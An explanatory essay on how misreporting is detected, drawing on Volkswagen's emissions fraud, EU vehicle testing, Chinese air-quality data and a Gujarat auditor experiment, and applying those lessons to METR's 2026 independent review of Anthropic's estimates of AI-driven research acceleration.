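Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees deleted documents as the company prepared to confess. The criminal penalty was $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. Civil settlements announced with the plea agreement added $1.5 billion, bringing the total to about $7,350 per car affected in the United States, more than a hundred times the civil penalty per truck engine in 1998. Buying back and repairing cars cost Volkswagen much more than these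 penalties and settlements. IAV, an engineering company that helped write the software, agreed to pay $35 million, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Volkswagen*.

LIBOR defendants could argue that a submission was an honest opinion, but Volkswagen could not make a similar argument about a program that compared a car's movements with the official test cycles. Establishing which individuals were responsible has been much slower. In 2017, American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. In Germany, former Audi chief executive Rupert Stadler confessed and received a suspended sentence in 2023. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison, the longer sentence being four and a half years. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive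 until 2015, began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. He denies the charges.

The cases were still going on in late 2026. In October, a court in Celle declared Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Stadler invalid, although shareholders had approved it, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). In November, dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported on the last of the Braunschweig trials, against six former managers and employees.

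### What carmakers could do legally

Carmakers could make a car look better in the laboratory without a defeat device. The ICCT compared official fuel consumption figures in Europe with records from drivers, company fleets and leasing firms. For cars sold in 2001, real consumption was about 9% above the official figure. By 2016 the gap had grown to about 42%, so a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 kilometres typically used about 7.1.

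Driving habits had not changed enough to explain that. Carmakers had learned to use the leeway in the old test procedure. They could choose favourable tyres, charge the battery beforehand, test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range and declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) value up to 4% below the measured one. Some of the improvement was real but larger in the test than on the road. For example, the car stood still for nearly a quarter of the old European test cycle, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saved more fuel in the test than it would for most drivers.

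Average official CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 31%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016. Adjusted for the ICCT's estimates of the gap between official and real-world emissions, the figures are about 185 and 168, a fall of around 10%. Roughly two-thirds of the reported reduction therefore did not occur on the road, and most of the practices that caused the gap were legal.

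Engine protection was a harder case. European law banned defeat devices but, like American law, made an exception for devices needed to protect the engine. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many carmakers did not deny that their software reduced emissions control, but said the exception allowed it.

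A common example was the "thermal window", which recirculated the full amount of exhaust only within a certain range of outside temperatures, 15°C to 33°C in the cases that reached the EU's Court of Justice. Volkswagen had installed this window with the update that was supposed to remove its original defeat device. The company argued that recirculation in colder air left deposits that could damage the engine.

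The court rejected most of this argument. It ruled in December 2020 that preventing wear or clogging was not enough to justify a defeat device. In July 2022 it added that the exception covers only an immediate risk of damage that would endanger people while the car is being driven, and only if no other technical solution existed when the model was approved. Even if a device meets those conditions, it is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal conditions. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year, so the court's answer left little room for the thermal windows in these cases. But that answer came more than a decade after the first of these cars went on sale, and until then a carmaker could claim to be within the law.

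### A baseline worth inflating

Europe replaced its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, the WLTP, between 2017 and 2019. The change briefly gave carmakers a reason to inflate their cars' CO2 values on the new test. The CO2 targets for 2020 and 2021 still depended on values from the old test, but later targets would be percentage cuts from a 2021 WLTP baseline. A high WLTP value therefore wouldn't hurt a carmaker in the first period and would make the next target easier to meet.

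The European Commission said in a July 2018 briefing paper that it had found signs of this. Carmakers declared WLTP values that were on average 4.5% higher than those measured in the same tests, and in some cases 13% higher. In some tests, the carmaker had also raised the measured value by turning off the system that stops the engine at a standstill, or by starting with a flat battery, which the engine had to burn fuel to recharge.

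Suppose that a carmaker's new cars really average 115 grams per kilometre and that it must cut emissions by 15% by 2025.

| Baseline | Declared value | Target for 2025 | Real cut needed from 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 115.0 | 97.8 | 15% |
| 4.5% too high | 120.2 | 102.1 | 11% |
| 13% too high | 130.0 | 110.5 | 4% |

A carmaker can have an innocent reason to declare a slightly high value, since regulators later check cars from the production line and a margin protects it if some do worse. That may explain part of the 4.5%, but it doesn't explain testing with a flat battery. The EU responded by calculating the baseline from measured values instead of declared ones, and by tightening the test procedure so that carmakers could no longer use these settings.

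Whether a carmaker wanted a high or low CO2 figure depended on the date. It wanted a low figure for its 2020 target and a high one for its baseline, and it would want a low one again from 2025. A regulator who checked only for figures that looked too low would have missed the inflated ones.

### Taking the test onto the road

European officials were working on road tests before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of the European data came from members of the group that was designing the new road test. This test, called Real Driving Emissions, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A car carries portable measuring equipment through traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, split about equally among city streets, country roads and motorways. The speed at each second cannot be set in advance, so software cannot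 match the trip to a stored speed curve.

The road test allowed higher emissions than the laboratory test. Regulators multiplied the NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre by a "conformity factor" to allow for error in the portable measuring equipment and, at first, to give carmakers time to redesign their engines.

| Stage | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
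| New models from January 2020 | 1.5, soon cut to 1.43 | 120, then 114 mg/km |
| New models from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor of 2.1 as a disguised increase in the limit. A lower EU court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue. The factor was generous, but far below the six or more times the limit that governments had found on the road.

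Roadside measurements have since found much lower NOx from diesel cars approved under the new test. The test still excludes extreme temperatures, high altitudes and very aggressive driving, and carmakers know where those boundaries are. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) therefore argues for systematic testing to find suspicious control strategies. The EPA took a similar approach a week after its notice to Volkswagen, telling carmakers that it might test their cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably encounter.

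The road test did not limit fuel consumption or CO2, but since 2021 the EU has required new cars to record their own fuel use. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their WLTP figures, around half the gap that the ICCT had measured under the old test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official CO2 values, mainly because owners charged them much less often than the test procedure assumed.

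### Released models and older baselines

Like a laboratory test of a car, a test of a released AI model may not reflect real use, because the company's own researchers may be working with stronger models. METR allowed for this in its study of Anthropic by including scores from unreleased models.

Suppose a company's best model rises from 100 to 120 points on a capability index over two years, before AI contributes much to research. A year later, its best internal model scores 140. Progress has gone from 10 points a year to 20, a multiple of 2. At the start of that third year, the company releases each model as soon as it is ready, but by the end it holds models for three months before release. If progress was steady during the year, the best released model scores 135 at the end of it. Measured on released models, progress is 15 points a year and the multiple is 1.5.

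The company could cause this unintentionally by holding models back for safety reasons. The figure falls only while the delay is growing, because a constant delay would shift the whole series by the same amount of time. The delay could easily grow just as models become powerful enough for a threshold to matter.

An AI company can also make its baseline too high, as some carmakers apparently did. Suppose the company retests its old 120-point model with better prompts and more computing power, and the score rises to 124. Early progress is now 12 points a year, and progress in the last year is only 16 (140 minus 124). This four-point change in one old score lowers the multiple from 2 to 1.33. Retesting is reasonable if the company treats every model the same way. If it retests only the model where the baseline ends, it raises the old rate and lowers the new one, and a reader who sees only the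 final multiple cannot tell.

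## Do the data show signs of misreporting, and who checks them?

Prosecutors in the LIBOR cases had emails, and Volkswagen eventually confessed. Without emails or a confession, researchers who suspect misreporting look for odd patterns across many reports, a sudden change when someone else starts doing the measuring, or disagreement with a second measurement. Much of the best evidence concerns pollution, because an outsider can often measure the same air or water again.

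### A pile of values just under the limit

Bunching, which Youle found in LIBOR submissions, can also occur just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold. To measure it, a researcher counts the reports in narrow bands and fits a smooth curve to the counts from bands well away from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many reports would have fallen near the threshold if nobody had cared about it.

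In this invented example, 570 factories report their emissions as a percentage of the legal limit.

| Reported emissions (limit = 100) | Factories | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | 121 | 120 | +1 |
| 80 to 90 | 109 | 110 | −1 |
| 90 to 100 | 160 | 100 | +60 |
| 100 to 110 | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| 110 to 120 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 120 to 130 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

There are 60 more factories just under the limit than the curve predicts, and 60 fewer just above it. A count of 100 would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a surplus of 60 is too large to be luck.

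But the researcher can't tell which factories are the extra 60. About 100 of the 160 factories in that band would have been there anyway, so an inspector who accused all 160 would be wrong most of the time. Even the extra 60 may be innocent, because a factory that really emitted 105 might have installed just enough equipment to get down to 98. The test also misses large lies, because a factory that emits 130 and reports 60 falls far outside the band.

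### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

China's central government used the number of "blue-sky days", days with an air pollution index of 100 or less, to grade cities. The grades affected local officials' chances of promotion, and the cities reported the readings themselves.

From 2006 to 2010, a city received the full 20 points for air quality if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those two levels, the score rose in a straight line, so each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. A day at 101 on the air pollution index lowered the score as much as a day at 300, but was much easier to turn into a blue-sky day.

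*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. It used confidential data on individual pollutants because the formula that converts concentrations into the index can itself create irregularities. In about half the cities, readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) showed a sharp break at the blue-sky limit, but readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide did not. PM10 was usually the pollutant that kept a day from counting as blue-sky, so officials had little to gain by changing the other two.

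Cities could also meet their targets honestly, by closing factories or banning cars for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this could produce extra days somewhat below the limit, but not a sharp break exactly at it. The weather also affects pollutant concentrations, so even when officials reduce emissions, some days should still end up just over the limit.

Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities in the same province on days with similar weather. The suspicious differences tended to occur when visibility was high and wind was low. Residents would have had little reason to doubt a good reading on a clear day. The comparison can't show which city in a pair had changed its data, and they call their evidence suggestive.

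Other sources also report signs of misreporting. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* finds a break at 100 in official data from 37 large cities, and the break grew after blue-sky days began to count towards a national award in 2003. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* cites the environmental consultant Steven Andrews' extreme example of Chengdu, which had 52 days just under the limit in 2007 and none just over. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days it reported each year. That would be 10 to 42 of every 250 reported days, but the estimate does not identify which ones.

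### When the measuring changes hands

China later automated its monitoring stations, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the readings. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a station switches over, so a jump in the reported figures suggests that the earlier ones were wrong. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from before and after the switch at 654 stations. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low (1 − 1/1.35).

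Part of the jump might come from innocent differences between the old and new instruments. But Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities, and the most polluted cities had the strongest reason to underreport. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so the old figures had probably led people to protect themselves less than they would have with accurate ones.

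An average understatement of 26% is too large to be explained only by officials lowering readings from just above 100 to just below it. They probably also lowered many readings far from the limit, which a test for bunching would not have detected.

Both sets of Chinese studies concern local governments, not firms. The officials wanted promotion rather than profit, and may have faced different penalties if caught. So the studies are better evidence about how to detect misreporting than about how often a company would misreport.

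In the United States, many monitors for particle pollution ran only once every six days, on a public schedule. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data, which cover every day, and found that the air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The difference was greatest in areas that risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped reduce pollution on those days. Because the unmonitored days were dirtier, even perfectly accurate monitors could give a misleading average, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results did.

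### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about firms comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an independent environmental audit every year. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

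The audit rules looked strict, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and cut off a polluting factory's water and electricity. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

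Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories required to submit these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

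The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

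Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. They didn't send the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers, but the rechecks put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit.

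| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Many auditors seem to have written down a figure just under the limit, even for factories that would have done better in an honest audit. The auditors' reports alone could not have established this, because the 73% could also mean that factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or that the government had set the limit at a level they could easily meet. In either case, the rechecks would have clustered under the limit too, and they did not. The rechecks also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported.

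Factories knew audit dates in advance, so some may have run cleaner on those days. That would explain part of the gap even if no one falsified a reading, but it would not easily explain why so many readings fell in the same narrow range.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

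Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, describes this as a 28% cut in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

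More accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times.

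### Which of the reforms mattered

The experiment tested the four reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There were too few factories to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor. With random assignment but no rechecks, it could pay the auditor extra on the side. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an independent auditor would have a reason to invent readings.

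Accuracy pay and rechecks both seem to have improved reporting. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the others. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked another of their clients there. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because audit firms that earned the higher fee still reported low readings at their old-system factories.

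Evidence from finance also suggests that it matters who pays the checker. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, but some agencies are paid by investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared the two kinds of rating for the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the issuer seemed to have more business at stake. Each company served as its own comparison, but the study was not an experiment.

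American lawmakers have mostly let companies keep choosing their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. A drawback of rotation is that a new auditor needs time to learn a complicated company's books. For such companies, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

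### What happened after the trial

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but also needed the High Court's consent, and did not introduce them until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecks and that officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later.

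In 2022, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), published a review of 26 audit reports from the later scheme. CAG's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between air readings taken by the scheme's auditors and those from government inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated the total pollution a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units. The regulator had not followed up on the missing estimates or published the reports.

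The CAG's sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the factories in the experiment, and the CAG did not measure how often auditors falsely reported compliance. Nobody seems to have repeated the surprise rechecks since the experiment, so it is unknown whether the auditors stayed honest. The researchers warned that the effects might fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

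India has since adopted part of the system nationally. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they audit. But the rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which could let some companies choose their own auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can come from how auditors are paid.

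### What each method needs

A test for bunching needs reports from many firms, or many reports from each firm. In the invented example, with a dozen factories instead of 570, about three would have fallen just under the limit where the curve predicted two, a difference that chance could easily explain. The handful of AI companies that might report a speedup are too few for such a test. One company's figures could be tested only if it reported very often, and even then, readings taken close together would largely repeat one another.

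A before-and-after comparison needs repeated reports, a known date on which the measuring changed, and a quantity that would otherwise have changed smoothly. Air pollution over hundreds of stations meets the last condition fairly well. AI progress may not, because a company's best score can rise sharply when it finishes a new model. If an outside evaluator took over the calculation in the same month, a jump in the speedup figure could come from the new model or from the change in who calculated it. The evaluator could separate the two causes by also recalculating the older figures.

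Rechecking needs a second measurement, but it can work with a single reporter and doesn't have to cover every reading. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and inspectors recheck a random 20% of all readings, they have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10). One mismatch is weak evidence of falsification when emissions vary from week to week, so the Gujarat scheme averaged the differences across nine pollutants before setting an auditor's pay.

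An AI company's benchmark scores are easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, because an outsider with access to the same model and test settings can run the test again. Rerunning the test would catch a false or carelessly produced score, but not a biased estimate of how much progress the company would have made without AI.

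## The checks applied to Anthropic's 2026 speedup estimates

In 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, rechecked Anthropic's speedup estimates. It reviewed two of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the danger from its models is low, and spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the two disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported that conclusion and how plainly it had described its own acceleration.

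### A staff survey with a missing answer

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report considered.

METR reviewed that argument in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was too weak to show this. The survey had too few respondents, and its framing and answer options were poor. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

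To see how much a miscount like this could matter, suppose a company asks ten researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. Nine say no, one leaves the question blank, and the company reports that none of the ten said yes. The error changes very little if the tenth person forgot to answer, but if that person would have said yes, the result is no longer unanimous. Even ten real noes would be weak evidence, because if a quarter of all staff thought the model could do the job, a random ten would still all say no about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power).

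Anthropic's miscount favoured its own conclusion. But any single error would either favour that conclusion or count against it, so we can't tell from this one whether the company's interests influenced the count.

METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR wrote that, without other evidence, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which allows for corrections Anthropic planned to make, still found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate.

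### What the July threshold excludes

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to Anthropic's safety policy since the previous report, along with changes to the reports' coverage dates, redactions and outside review.

The July wording excludes a rise in researchers' productivity that does not double overall progress, and a doubling that comes from hiring or buying more chips. The policy is concerned with acceleration that leads to more acceleration, and extra staff don't create more capable researchers the way AI systems can help build better AI systems. A burst of progress that seems likely to fade would not meet the test for the same reason.

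Doubling the average rate of progress from before AI contributed much is not enough to reach the threshold either, because the threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate from that period. Suppose a company's capability index used to rise by 10 points a year on average, but by 11 points a year over its best three model generations. The threshold is then 22 points a year, so a rise of 20 points falls short even though it is double the old average. Using the fastest rate prevents a false alarm after a slow spell. It also means that a multiple measured against an average, as METR's later was, does not show whether the company has reached the threshold.

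Another clause makes the test easier to meet by letting Anthropic cross the threshold if it expects a doubling it has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. Anthropic relied on this clause on November 10, when it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

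### Two versions of the August report

The August report covered models up to July 15. According to the summary of its public version in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software, and AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

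Anthropic also gave METR a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Its public statement that the factor was "not yet" two was firmer.

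METR took the private report's figures for one leading indicator, a measure that tends to show a change early, and calculated that it was rising 1.97 times as fast as before. If the earlier rate had been just 1.5% lower, the multiple would have been exactly 2. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so the data could not show whether the company was above or below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it thought the public version understated the acceleration.

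METR published its review of the August report on November 5. It called the line an "early warning threshold", meaning one that a company should reach before its models become very dangerous. METR could therefore agree that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low while finding it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by July 15, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not yet done so in July. By November, Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it, based on the company's policy and METR's findings about progress up to October.

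### Eleven weeks with internal data

Those findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on the same day as the review. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

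Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the project, mostly to analyse data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented". The access covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR saw more than it had expected to. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it analysed scores that Anthropic had recorded.

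Most of the published numbers rest on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few models have taken every test, so the index relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the theory:

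share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty solves half the tasks. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger solves 73%. The same gain raises a much stronger model's score only from 95% to 98%. Easy benchmarks are therefore of little use for measuring the newest models, so the index depends on harder ones, which have fewer results.

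To find the progress multiple, an analyst plots the index against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the later slope by the earlier. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report what METR found:

| Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Progress multiple since October 2025, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other specifications | 1.1 to 2.9 |
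| The same with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress multiple | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Researcher uplift in informal staff polls | About 12 |

The threshold of 2 lies well inside the confidence interval. Interpreted loosely, the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the multiple is above 2. It accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for uncertainty about which models to include or which method to use.

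The wide range across specifications comes largely from assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, for a multiple of 1.9. If the hardest tasks are closer in difficulty to the others than the analyst assumed, the recent gains are smaller. Reducing them by a third gives 12.7 points a year and a multiple of about 1.3, while increasing them by a third gives 25.3 and a multiple of about 2.5. Neither adjustment changes any test result or the order of the models. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

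METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is a poor estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. A relatively slow period before late 2025 could also have raised Anthropic's multiple.

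METR's overall judgement of about 2 draws on more than the AECI. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

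A faster rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very uncertain about this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

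One interview suggests how AI could have this effect. A researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but that with AI's help they were trying far more of their ideas.

The 80% guess also affects what "twice as fast" means. If progress is 2 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI is therefore making progress 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). A company in this position could truthfully report both that it was moving twice as fast as before and that AI had not yet doubled its speed.

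Anthropic's threshold does not fully resolve this ambiguity, so two careful readers could apply it to the same figures and disagree. It requires progress to be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the figures above do not meet that test. But under the policy's other condition, automation need only plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would be unnecessary if AI had to explain all of it.

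The staff polls provide little help, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Employees voted by adding emoji reactions to a message on Slack, the company's chat system, where colleagues can see one another's reactions, so the votes may not be independent. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Even if that figure were accurate, it would fit a progress multiple anywhere from about 1.55 to 2.2 in the Cobb-Douglas model from earlier, as labour's weight goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

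### The evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included forecasts for future models and an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

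Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as profit, because if Anthropic has found ways to double its pace, publishing them could help its rivals do the same.

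Because some of the evidence is redacted, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR wrote. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### The four checks

As at the LIBOR banks, much of the record consists of judgements that nobody can check against a recorded fact. Anthropic had to estimate how quickly it would have progressed without AI, and then decide how to describe a central estimate just below two. Its published wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is defensible as an honest statement of its view, because it believed the true figure was probably below its own estimate. McCandlish has also said that it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. But the public wording left out that Anthropic thought a figure above two was plausible.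 The company was sure enough of this to write it down for METR, and a regulator deciding whether to look more closely would have wanted to know it.

Anthropic's own model also produces the most prominent figure, since the company designed the AECI and most of the benchmarks in it. There are good reasons to use private benchmarks, since models soon outgrow public ones, which developers can also train on, even by accident. But an outsider cannot reconstruct the index from public results, just as a depositor could not recalculate a bank's risk weights. METR partly addressed this by running the analysis under different assumptions and publishing the full range of results. It did not rerun the tests on the unreleased models, so it could have caught a biased calculation more easily than a wrong score. The comparison with other developers resembles the studies of banks that lent to the same company,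 except that two banks' estimates should agree about a shared borrower, while two AI companies may be progressing at different speeds.

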